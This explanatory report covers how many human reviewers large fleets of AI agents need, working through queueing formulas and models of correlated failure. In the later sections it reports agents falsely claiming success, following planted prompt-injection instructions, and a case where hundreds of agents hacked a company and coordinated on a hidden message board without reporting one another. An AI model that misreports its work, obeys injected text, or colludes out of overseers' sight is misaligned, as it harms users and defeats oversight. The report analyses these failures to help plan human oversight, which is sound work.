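# Correlated failures and the staffing of human oversight for large fleets of AI agents

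## How a few people oversee many agents

Companies that run AI agents, which are systems that act on their own in software or in a vehicle, seldom assign a person to each one. Instead, a small group of reviewers is responsible for a whole fleet. When an agent meets something it cannot or is not allowed to settle alone, it sends them an escalation, which is a request for a person's decision. This is cheap because most agents need nobody most of the time. Engineers usually work out how many reviewers to employ using a calculation from queueing theory, a branch of probability that grew out of the sizing of telephone exchanges. The calculation treats escalations as rare and unrelated to one another. A staff of this size may not be able to cope when one event affects many agents within minutes, as a power cut did to robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

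*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a queueing estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. If an emergency left vehicles needing remote drivers at the same time, those operators would face 147,000 requests, nearly eight each.

### Approving, answering and monitoring

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight broadly as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. For staffing, it helps to divide oversight by who starts the exchange, because that affects what makes the reviewers' workload grow.

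Under approval, an agent proposes an action and waits for a person to agree before taking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default, with users approving each action by hand, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes. Willison reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions in most plans from 14 August 2026. The robotaxi company Motional uses approval when a car meets, for example, unusual traffic controls at a pickup point. The car stops and sends its proposed plan to a centre in Las Vegas, where a person approves the plan or suggests another path. Motional described this process in its reply to a letter that Senator Edward Markey sent to seven self-driving companies in February 2026. Markey's office published the replies in one file, which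 opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

Answering is a looser arrangement, in which the agent asks a person a question and then decides what to do with the reply. Claude Code asks questions when a request is vague or when several approaches look reasonable. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns, each running from when the agent starts work to when it stops. When the agent stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 13% of the time it was to clarify an incomplete request. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its remote assistance the same way.

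Monitoring means watching agents work and stepping in without being asked. Claude Code users do this when they interrupt it, which new users did in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also turned on full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, so they seem to have replaced some approval with monitoring. California's rules for testing robotaxis with nobody at the wheel require a remote operator who can monitor the car and control it when needed, as Daw, Hampshire and Pender explained in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019).

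The work of approving agents' actions and answering their questions grows in proportion to how many consequential actions they take and how often they meet something unfamiliar, respectively. Monitoring takes people's time for as long as the agents run, even when nothing happens, so it requires a high ratio of people to agents. According to a commentary in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, a rule they have since loosened. Large fleets with few people therefore depend mostly on approvals and answers, because requests for these arrive one at a time and can wait in a queue. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the wider change as a move from giving commands to allocating attention.

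### Waymo's remote assistants

The best public figures on a few people overseeing a large fleet come from Waymo. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one on-duty assistant for every 43 cars. The total workforce is larger. Some of the cars are parked or charging at any moment, so the number of cars in traffic per on-duty assistant must be somewhat lower.

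An assistant may check whether a car is empty or clean, give the car information about an ambiguous situation, or suggest a path around an obstacle, but may not steer or otherwise drive. Assistants wait in what Waymo's letter to Markey calls a "work assignment pool", take a request from whichever car has sent one, and return to the pool, usually within seconds. They do not watch particular cars in case something goes wrong. The car keeps driving while it gets help and can reject the advice. A smaller group within the 70, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police, riders and towing. All its members work in the United States, while about half of all assistants work in the Philippines. The team can also prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour off a fast road onto the shoulder. This is its only tool that comes close to driving, and nobody had used it outside training by the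 date of the letter.

An assistant's bad advice can cause harm even though the car can refuse it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A wrong answer given in haste can therefore affect how a car drives, which matters for any plan to have assistants answer faster when requests pile up.

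How often the cars ask for help is not public, and all seven companies refused to give Markey the figure. Waymo said only that the rate per mile has fallen as its software improves, and that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before a person replies. At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo's fleet completes about 2,400 an hour, and 70 assistants can supply at most 70 hours of work in that hour. The average ride can therefore take up at most about 1 minute 45 seconds of an assistant's time. The true figure is probably well below this, because no queue runs well when everyone is busy all the time.

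The February ratio may also be out of date. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with commercial Waymo service by September and noted that the company does not release its exact fleet size. New cities can raise the rate of requests as well as the number of cars, because vehicles there keep meeting situations they have no script for, as The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

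### From escalations to reviewers

With the missing figure, anyone could check Waymo's staffing with a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose, for example, that a company runs 10,000 software agents and each escalates on average once every 100 hours. The arrival rate (λ) is then 10,000 divided by 100, or 100 escalations an hour.

The second ingredient is the service time, the time a reviewer spends on one escalation. If it averages 6 minutes, one reviewer can finish 10 escalations an hour (this rate is μ). A careful company would count not only the minutes on screen but also the rework needed when the reviewer misses an error. *Queue & AI* (2026), a queueing model of work that people share with AI, includes this rework and shows that a tool that drafts in seconds can still use more human attention than it saves.

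Multiplying the arrival rate by the service time gives the offered load:

$$a = \frac{\lambda}{\mu} = 100 \text{ per hour} \times 0.1 \text{ hour} = 10.$$

The offered load is the average number of reviewers whom the work keeps busy. If it is ten, ten reviewers are not enough. Escalations arrive unevenly, and time that reviewers spend idle during a slow spell can't be used on the next cluster, so the queue would grow without limit. Utilisation, the offered load divided by the number of reviewers *s*, has to stay below 1, and in practice well below it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says companies that deploy agents should set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and, above it, slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add people.

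How far below 1 utilization must stay depends on how unevenly escalations arrive. The standard calculation assumes a Poisson process, in which escalations arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. This is a natural assumption for a large fleet. When thousands of agents each escalate rarely, and none does so because another did, the combined stream is very close to a Poisson process whatever the habits of the individual agents. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so an average of 100 escalations an hour has a standard deviation of 10, and about 95% of hours bring between 80 and 120.

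Designers of oversight for AI agents have adopted this assumption. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, models escalations as Poisson arrivals and review times as exponential, a distribution in which short reviews are common and long ones rare. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also uses exponential review times, with one shared queue and a team of identical experts. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (2026) simulates mixed teams of developers and agents. It draws each sprint's escalations from a Poisson distribution whose mean rises with the amount of work the agents finish and with the shortcuts that have built up in the code. These shortcuts are a shared condition that can raise the rate for all agents together, but once the rate is set, the escalations are independent.

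### The Erlang C formula

Given Poisson arrivals, exponential review times and *s* reviewers who share one queue, the probability that a new escalation finds everyone busy has an exact formula. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published it in 1917 for telephone exchanges, and it is now known as Erlang C:

$$C(s,a) = \frac{\dfrac{a^s}{s!}\,\dfrac{s}{s-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^s}{s!}\,\dfrac{s}{s-a}}$$

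Each term of the sum is the relative weight of a state in which exactly *k* reviewers are busy and at least one is free. The expression on top is the combined weight of every state in which all *s* are busy, with any number of escalations queueing behind them. The formula is thus the share of time during which a newcomer would have to wait. The mean wait follows from it:

$$W = \frac{C(s,a)}{s\mu - \lambda}$$

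The denominator of this second fraction is the spare capacity, the number of escalations per hour that the team could handle beyond those that arrive. *SARC* gives the same formula but defines λ as the rate per agent. The rate has to cover every agent that shares the queue, so a company that followed *SARC*'s definition literally would hire enough staff for only one agent.

For the 10,000 agents, take 16 reviewers. The top of Erlang C comes to about 1,275 and the sum below it to about 20,953, so the probability of waiting is 1,275 / 22,228, or 5.7%. Spare capacity is 160 − 100 = 60 escalations an hour. The mean wait is 0.057 / 60 of an hour, which is 3.4 seconds. Most escalations wait no time at all, and the unlucky 6% wait a minute on average. Smaller teams fare worse, and the decline is steep near ten:

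| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Escalations that wait | Mean wait, all escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 4 min 6 s |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 81 s |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 34 s |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 16 s |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 7 s |
| 16 | 63% | 6% | 3.4 s |

Sixteen people for 10,000 agents is one person for every 625 agents, a much lower ratio of staff to agents than Waymo's. To keep 16 people on duty around the clock, the company needs at least 68 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

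The wait also rises steeply if the staff stays at 16 and the agents ask more often. At 130 escalations an hour, the mean wait rises from 3.4 seconds to 40 seconds. At 150 it is over 4 minutes, and at 160 the queue grows without limit. A company can cause this by lowering the escalation threshold, the level of risk or uncertainty above which an agent must ask. *SARC* sensibly concludes that nobody should set the threshold without consulting the staffing plan.

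Whether a wait of a few seconds is short enough depends on the action. *SARC* describes a purchasing agent that must hold any order of €50,000 or more until a manager rules on it, with a limit of 600 seconds. If the 10,000 agents in the example worked under that limit, an escalation would wait longer than 600 seconds for a reviewer about once in 380,000 cases, or two or three times a year. The review itself is more likely to exceed the limit, since exponential review times with a mean of 6 minutes run past 10 minutes in 19% of cases. *SARC* compares the limit only with the expected wait in the queue. A company with a hard deadline would have to add the review time to that wait, and might find that shorter reviews help more than extra reviewers.

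### The square-root rule

Erlang C gives the delay for a chosen number of reviewers but no feel for what the number should be. A simple approximation does. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, write it as

$$s = a + \beta\sqrt{a},$$

where β is a positive constant that the company picks according to how much waiting it will tolerate. They derive it by imagining, for a moment, an unlimited supply of reviewers. Nobody then waits, and the number of busy reviewers follows a Poisson distribution with mean *a* and standard deviation √*a*. To have enough people most of the time, a company needs the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. For the example, 16 = 10 + 1.9 × √10, so β is about 1.9.

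Using the imaginary team underestimates the chance of delay because that team never has a backlog to clear. For β = 1.9, the estimate is near 3%, about half the exact 5.7%. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues point out this bias themselves. The rule is good for a first estimate of the headcount, which can then be checked with Erlang C.

The main lesson of the square-root rule is that larger fleets need proportionally less slack. If the fleet grows tenfold, to 100,000 agents, the offered load rises to 100, but its square root rises only from 3.2 to 10, and the slack from 6 reviewers to 19. With a team of 119, an escalation has about a 4% chance of waiting, slightly better than before, even though each reviewer is busy 84% of the time instead of 62.5%. If the company kept the slack at 6, for a team of 106, about 45% of escalations would wait. If it hired 160 reviewers, ten times the original team,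 hardly any would wait, but more than a third of the staff would be idle at any moment.

Larger pools need proportionally less slack because independent fluctuations partly cancel. Some agents escalate more than usual while others escalate less, and these differences cancel more completely as the number of agents grows. Sharing a queue also prevents one reviewer from sitting idle while an escalation waits for another. If the 10,000 agents are divided into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own three reviewers, 9% of escalations have to wait, and the average wait across all escalations is 16 seconds. Those 30 reviewers do worse than 16 in a single pool. The same reasoning supports Waymo's single pool and remote assistance in general. Daw and colleagues start with one safety driver for each car at all times, and replace that arrangement with what they liken to a call centre for driverless cars.

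The saving depends entirely on fluctuations in the agents' need for review cancelling out, which requires the agents to fail independently. This is easy to miss while everything goes well. Following the rule leaves a large fleet with very little spare capacity for each agent. The small fleet has 6 spare reviewers per 10,000 agents, and the large one has fewer than 2.

### What the 3.4 seconds rest on

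The calculation that made 16 reviewers seem like more than enough relied on several assumptions, the first being that the average rate is steady. Real rates vary with the time of day, but a company can forecast that and repeat the calculation for each hour, much as Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. Rates also shift as software changes, which complicates planning but is not a serious threat when the shift is slow. Motional, for example, wrote that help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now.

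The full benefit of scale also requires that every reviewer be able to take every escalation. Waymo sends each request only to an assistant certified for that kind of request, which splits the pool into smaller, overlapping ones and loses some of that benefit. The most serious events go only to the Event Response Team, so Waymo's capacity to handle many of them in the same hour depends on the size of that team, which it has not published.

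Erlang C measures how soon a reviewer answers and has no term for whether the answer is right. It also treats the five-hundredth answer of the day as being as quick and as sound as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a guard on an agent's actions that escalates five hundred times a day can leave people less safe than one that escalates five times, because the stream of requests wears down the reviewer. Approval may be weak even when requests are few. In a test that Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic, which published the result, has an interest in showing that its automated approval does better (it would have blocked 89%), but the human figure is low enough to matter whatever the comparison.

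The model requires that waiting do no harm and that each escalation stay in the queue until a reviewer takes it. Most of Waymo's cars instead resolve the problem themselves and withdraw the request. When they can do this, the real queue is shorter than the formula predicts.

The Poisson model also assumes that escalations arrive independently, one at a time. Some designs break this assumption on purpose. In the look-ahead assistance that Daw and colleagues study, a single car's request sends a batch of simulated scenarios to many people at once. More often, the assumption fails because something affects many agents together. The number of escalations then varies more than the model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion.

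The result depends most on the escalations being independent. In the example, reviewers receive an average of 10 escalations every six minutes. If the escalations are independent, a six-minute period with 30 or more should occur about once in 45 years, which is too rare to justify keeping staff in reserve. But a single faulty update would cause such a period if it made 30 agents, or 0.3% of the fleet, escalate within the same six minutes.

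## What makes many agents fail at the same time

A common cause is a single fault, input or event that makes many agents fail or escalate together, such as the update that makes 30 agents escalate in six minutes. Agents also fail together when they lose a service they all depend on, when the world around them changes, when they all read the same hostile input, or when one faulty agent affects the others. For reviewers, these causes differ mainly in how fast they spread and how easy they are to notice. There is time to call in more staff if a fault spreads over days, but not if it reaches the whole fleet in a second. Reviewers hear of a failure only if the agent, or an automated check on it, detects the problem.

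### Faulty updates

Large fleets usually run on one model and one set of surrounding software, so a mistake in either affects every agent that uses the faulty part. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such mistakes in spring 2026. In one, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered its coding agent's default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. In another, on 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later.

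The mistake most relevant to oversight came on 26 March, when Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour, to make resumed sessions faster. The deletion should have happened once, when the session resumed, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. The agent kept working while it lost the record of why it had chosen its approach. It became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. An agent that waits over an hour for a reviewer's answer would probably count as idle too. If so, a fault like this would most affect agents that had already asked for help.

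Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The faulty change made on 26 March had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. The three mistakes affected different users on different schedules, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic says users' reports led to the discovery and mentions no warning from the agents.

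A faulty update may also reach only part of a fleet. InfoQ (2025), summarising Anthropic's own account, describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault corrupted the output of several models for days, and a third affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, which delayed the diagnosis. Anthropic marked the problem resolved on 17 September in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

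Other faults are easy to notice but slow to repair. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others could not start properly and so could not download a correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which took some organisations days. Anthropic could send its corrections over the network because the affected agents still worked. If a company's update cut off its vehicles' connections, technicians would have to repair each vehicle in person, wherever it was in the city.

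### Loss of a shared service

Failures of cloud platforms, networks and model providers arrive faster than most faulty updates. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage that began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automated system that keeps a database service's internet addresses up to date. One copy of a program, running late, replaced a newer set of addresses with an old set. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left the database in the Northern Virginia region without an address, so every new attempt to connect to it failed immediately. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services that stopped or had trouble, along with thousands of websites.

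How many agents such an outage affects depends on how the company has built its fleet. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. Agents that relied on Northern Virginia were unable to start a new server or open a new connection there.

AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 am, but the outage continued for almost 12 hours. By then, the physical servers that host customers' virtual servers had lost their registration with the system that manages them, and that system tried to renew all the registrations at once. There were so many that renewals expired before they were complete and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting the managing system, which took until 5:28 am. Human reviewers could be overwhelmed in the same way if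 agents resend every escalation that has gone unanswered for a few minutes.

The outage also affected the people who might have helped. Amazon Connect, which companies use to run contact centres, had errors for much of the time between 11:56 pm and 1:20 pm. Callers heard busy tones, and some contact-centre staff could not sign in. AWS customers could not open support cases until 2:40 am. If a company runs its agents and its reviewers' screens on the same cloud region, a single fault can increase escalations and prevent reviewers from answering them.

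An outage at a model provider is usually shorter, but it affects the part of the agent that makes decisions. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's models returned errors for 1 hour 18 minutes, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page from the outage-tracking service IsAIDownNow. Anthropic found the cause within 8 minutes of its first notice and deployed a fix 10 minutes later. The errors affected at least five Claude models at once, so dividing agents among those models would have given a company little protection. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had posted another notice, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026), about degraded performance across the same products.

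An agent that cannot reach its model cannot decide to ask for help, so the software around it has to detect the error and raise the escalation. When the model works but a tool or application fails, the agent can see the error but often handles it badly. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in simulated workplaces, some with a deliberate fault. The agents mishandled the fault in 49.7% of runs with one, for example by repeating an action without checking whether the first attempt had worked. They falsely claimed success in 39.8% of runs with a fault, compared with 27.4% of matching runs without one. Not every mishandled fault ruined the task, but the number of escalations during an outage may still be a poor measure of how many agents are in trouble.

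### A change in the world

Many agents can need help at once even when each one works as designed. The clearest documented case is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which left many robotaxis facing dark traffic lights. Agents that handle invoices could face a similar problem if a large supplier changed its form overnight, as could agents that book travel if an airline suddenly cancelled its flights.

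The event may take seconds, but agents encounter it at different times in their work, so escalations build up over minutes or hours. After a power cut, cars reach the unlit traffic signals one after another, and invoices in a new form arrive through the day. The share of the fleet affected depends on where the agents are and what they are doing. A power cut affects the cars in one district, and a new invoice form affects only the agents that deal with that supplier.

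An unfamiliar situation that affects many agents at once is the common cause most likely to produce escalations, because companies set the escalation threshold to catch such situations. Each agent is right to ask when it is unsure, but a thousand agents asking at once produce a flood of requests. The company has no faulty update to withdraw, so the requests continue until conditions return to normal or someone gives the agents a rule that covers the new situation.

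Using different models for different agents offers limited protection against simultaneous failures. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for using AI systems to audit AI agents, notes that systems that share no components can still fail on the same inputs if those inputs are hard for all of them. For example, a junction where the traffic lights are out is harder than a normal one for any company's self-driving car.

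### Hostile inputs

Agents read web pages, documents, messages and add-ons written by strangers, and some of these contain instructions meant for agents. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

A test in June 2026 suggests how many agents a single malicious add-on could reach. The security firm AIR published an add-on that claimed to help agents build web pages. Every security scanner it tried marked the add-on as safe, and by AIR's count it reached about 26,000 agents, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The add-on was harmless and collected only the user's email address, but AIR said a real attacker with the same access could have read files, moved data or reached companies'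 internal systems. AIR sells security, so it has a reason to present the danger as large, and the agents belonged to many users rather than to one fleet. The scanners' failure still matters because an automated check that passes an input will not escalate it.

How fast such an attack spreads depends on how the agents come across the material. A page that every agent in a fleet consults each morning could affect all of them within minutes, while an add-on spreads only as fast as people install it.

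In the simulated workplaces of *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, agents followed planted hostile instructions in 11.1% of the runs that contained them. This is an average over 16 models, so the rate in a single fleet may be far from 11%. If all the agents run on one model and read the same text, they may nearly all resist it or nearly all follow it. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the second case, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The agents that follow the instruction are also the least likely to report it, so any escalations would come mostly from those that resisted.

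### Faults that spread between agents

Contagion, unlike the causes described so far, requires contact between agents. A failing agent makes others fail by sending them a message, a file or finished work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an everyday version, in which an agent accepts another's mistake as correct and builds on it. It cites a study by Barrak of a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

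In the largest documented case, OpenAI's agents, working on tests of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI's researchers described the incident at a security conference on 5 August 2026. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack (Wu, Ying et al., 2026, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*). *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that it should continue because of "peers doing it".

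Anderson points out that there is no evidence that any of these agents tried to report or stop the others. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests, so an automated check could not escalate the problem either. The company cleared the board once without recognising what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

It is less certain that the agents corrupted one another. Anderson thinks they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may mainly have encouraged existing behaviour. Wu and colleagues likewise allow that the agents may have arrived there independently or because they had the same information. They tested one part of the contagion explanation by giving agents a half-finished piece of harmful work and telling them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal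 tasks but in 40–95% of cases after receiving the harmful work. Plain requests to do the same harm succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often. An agent that would rarely start something harmful may therefore readily continue it. However, each test involved only one handover, using material the researchers had created, and no outbreak took place.

Cutting the links between agents stops a failure that spreads from one agent to another. It doesn't help when the agents are all responding to the same feature of a shared environment, such as a common code repository, because each will fail until someone removes that feature.

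### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers faced common causes long before AI agents, mainly in nuclear plants and aircraft, where designers install two or three copies of a safeguard in case one fails. The simplest way to allow for shared faults is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike all the units together, and that the rest are independent. If each unit fails with probability *p* when needed, the chance that two fail together is

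$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would both fail once in a million demands if their failures were independent. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables every copy. If that share is 5%, the shared cause disables both safeguards 50 times in a million demands (0.05 × 0.001), and separate failures coincide about 0.9 times in a million. Joint failure is then about 51 times as likely as under independence, or once in roughly 20,000 demands. A third safeguard hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Under independence it would reduce the risk to once in a billion, but under the beta-factor model the risk stays near once in 20,000 however many copies the designer adds.

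Several recent papers apply the same reasoning to AI. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that with probability ρ a group of agents all share one outcome, right or wrong, and that otherwise they are independent. When failures are rare this gives nearly the same answer as the beta-factor model with β equal to ρ. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses the beta factor for AI systems that check other AI systems, and lets each component they have in common add its own chance of a shared miss. It also puts a limit on the value of extra checkers. In the standard formula, *n* opinions whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

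$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As *n* grows this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 no number of checkers is worth more than two.

For a fleet, the model implies long quiet periods followed by the failure of every agent at once. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents each escalate once every 100 hours. Suppose 5% of those escalations have a common cause. Each agent then escalates for that reason once every 2,000 hours, or about every 83 days, and all 10,000 do so at the same moment. The long-run average is still 100 escalations an hour.

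### Shock models

Most of the incidents above did not reach everyone. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests at its worst, and the AWS outage began in one region. Engineers describe such events with shock models, in which shocks arrive at random and each shock hits any given unit with probability *q*. The beta-factor model is the special case where *q* is 1. If shared shocks still cause 5% of each safeguard's failures but *q* is 0.1, two safeguards are about six times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent, compared with 51 times under the beta-factor model.

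Common causes are a bigger problem for a fleet of thousands, because even a small share of the fleet is a lot of agents. The table holds the common share at 5% for the fleet of 10,000, which means an average of 5 escalations an hour from common causes, and varies only how many agents each shock hits.

| Share of the fleet hit by each shock | Agents that escalate together | Average time between shocks |
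|---|---|---|
| 100% (beta-factor model) | 10,000 | 83 days |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 8 days |
| 1% | about 100 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 2 hours |

All four fleets have the same number of escalations in a year and the same common share, but the reviewers' work would be spread very differently over the year. At 0.1%, the shocks barely stand out from normal variation, while at 10%, a team can have an easy week and then get a thousand requests at once. A company that knows only its common share can't tell which of these situations to prepare for. Real shocks also vary in size, so a realistic model would let *q* change from one event to the next.

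### Contagion models

Contagion models, unlike beta-factor and shock models, include the effect of one agent's failure on other agents, and they predict a different pattern of failures over time. The main quantity is *R*, the average number of further agents that each failing agent causes to fail before someone corrects it. If *R* is below 1, outbreaks die out, and one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures in total, including the first (two if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9). If *R* is above 1, a single failure can spread until few unaffected agents remain. For example, if each failing agent caused two more to fail ten minutes later and none after that, 127 agents would have failed after one hour and more than 8,000 after two. Reviewers would get some warning, but only if they recognised that the early failures were related.

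What makes an agent adopt another's error matters too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a single false claim that spreads through a group of agents. In its simplest form, an agent with *k* neighbours that already accept the claim adopts it in the next step with probability

$$1-e^{-bk},$$

where *b* measures how readily the claim passes along one link. If *b* is 0.2, one such neighbour gives an 18% chance and five give 63%. Every neighbour counts, and the first counts most.

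*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found a different pattern in how agents built on language models adopt claims. The adoption curve was S-shaped, so one source had little effect but several together could lead an agent to accept a claim. If this holds in working fleets, a lone faulty agent is less dangerous than the simple formula implies, and a tightly connected cluster of them is more dangerous. In the same experiments, preventing a belief was easier than removing it once established, so repairing the agent where an error began may leave the error in the others.

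### The missing data

To estimate the common share for a fleet, a company would need to record the time and cause of every failure, including those that produced no escalation. For each event, it would also need to record how many agents were exposed, how many were affected, and which model version, cloud region, instructions and tools they shared. The common share is the number of failures in shared events divided by the total number of failures. The company could estimate *q* in the shock model from the sizes of the events. Nuclear operators in several countries have pooled records of this kind since the 1990s.

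No company that runs a large fleet of AI agents appears to have published such figures. The robotaxi companies would not even tell Senator Markey how often their cars request help. Postmortems describe the shared events but omit the ordinary failures needed for the denominator, and outage notices usually give the duration but not the share of users affected.

The closest published measurements come from laboratory tests on small groups of agents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that one agent in a pair was far more likely to fail when the other failed. The odds rose about 18-fold in the arrangement with the weakest correlation, which used models from different vendors, and 784-fold in the one with the strongest, where two copies of one model worked in sequence. Part of the 784-fold increase could come from the first agent passing bad work to the second, but paired agents that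 never saw each other's work also failed together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes that companies measure this correlation for each pair of AI checkers and each type of task, and assume it is high until they have the data.

Measurements on pairs can still underestimate how often many agents fail at once, which matters most for a fleet. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a statistical model fitted to the agreement between pairs predicted that all 67 language models tested would fail together on 2.3% of problems, but they did so on 5.2%. An overseer of thousands of agents needs to know how often hundreds fail at once, and can learn this only from records of working fleets.

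Rough arithmetic suggests that 5% is not a pessimistic guess. Suppose a model provider has an incident every ten days, the interval between Anthropic's two notices in November 2026, and each incident makes every agent escalate once. For an agent that otherwise asks for help every 100 hours, 29% of escalations would then come from those incidents. If each incident affected only a tenth of the fleet, the share would be 4%. Two incidents are far too few to establish a rate, and the result depends heavily on the share of agents affected, which is not in the notices.

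## How correlation changes the number of reviewers needed

Nobody has published the common share for a working fleet, but a company can calculate how many more reviewers it would need if its agents had a slight tendency to escalate together. The square-root rule sets the number of spare reviewers in proportion to the standard deviation of the workload. Correlation between agents raises that standard deviation, and the effect grows with the size of the fleet.

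### From correlation to variance

Suppose each of *N* agents escalates at most once in a given hour, with probability *p*. Each agent's count for the hour is then 0 or 1, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the agents are independent, the variance of the total count is the sum of these variances, *Np*(1 − *p*).

If the agents are correlated, each pair adds something too. The correlation *r* between two agents is their covariance (a measure of how far they stray from average together) divided by the variance of one of them, so the covariance is *rp*(1 − *p*). Each of the *N* agents has *N* − 1 partners, which makes *N*(*N* − 1) such terms. Adding them gives

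$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\,r\,p(1-p) = Np(1-p)\big[1+(N-1)r\big].$$

If 10,000 agents each escalate with probability 0.01 in a given hour, the average is 100 escalations an hour, whether or not the agents are correlated. If they are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is just under 10. If the correlation *r* between any two agents is 0.01, the variance is about 101 times as large, or about 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 100. An hour with 200 escalations is then about one standard deviation above average, compared with about ten for independent agents.

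A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in any two agents. When one agent escalates, the chance that another particular agent escalates in the same hour rises from 1% to about 2%. Over a year, the two would escalate in the same hour 0.9 times on average if they were independent and 1.7 times if they were correlated. The effect on the fleet is large only because 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs. For a fleet of that size, a correlation of 0.0001 is enough to double the variance. In a pilot project with 10 agents, a correlation of 0.01 raises the variance by just 9%. A company could test its agents carefully, see escalations that look independent, and discover the problem only after expanding its fleet.

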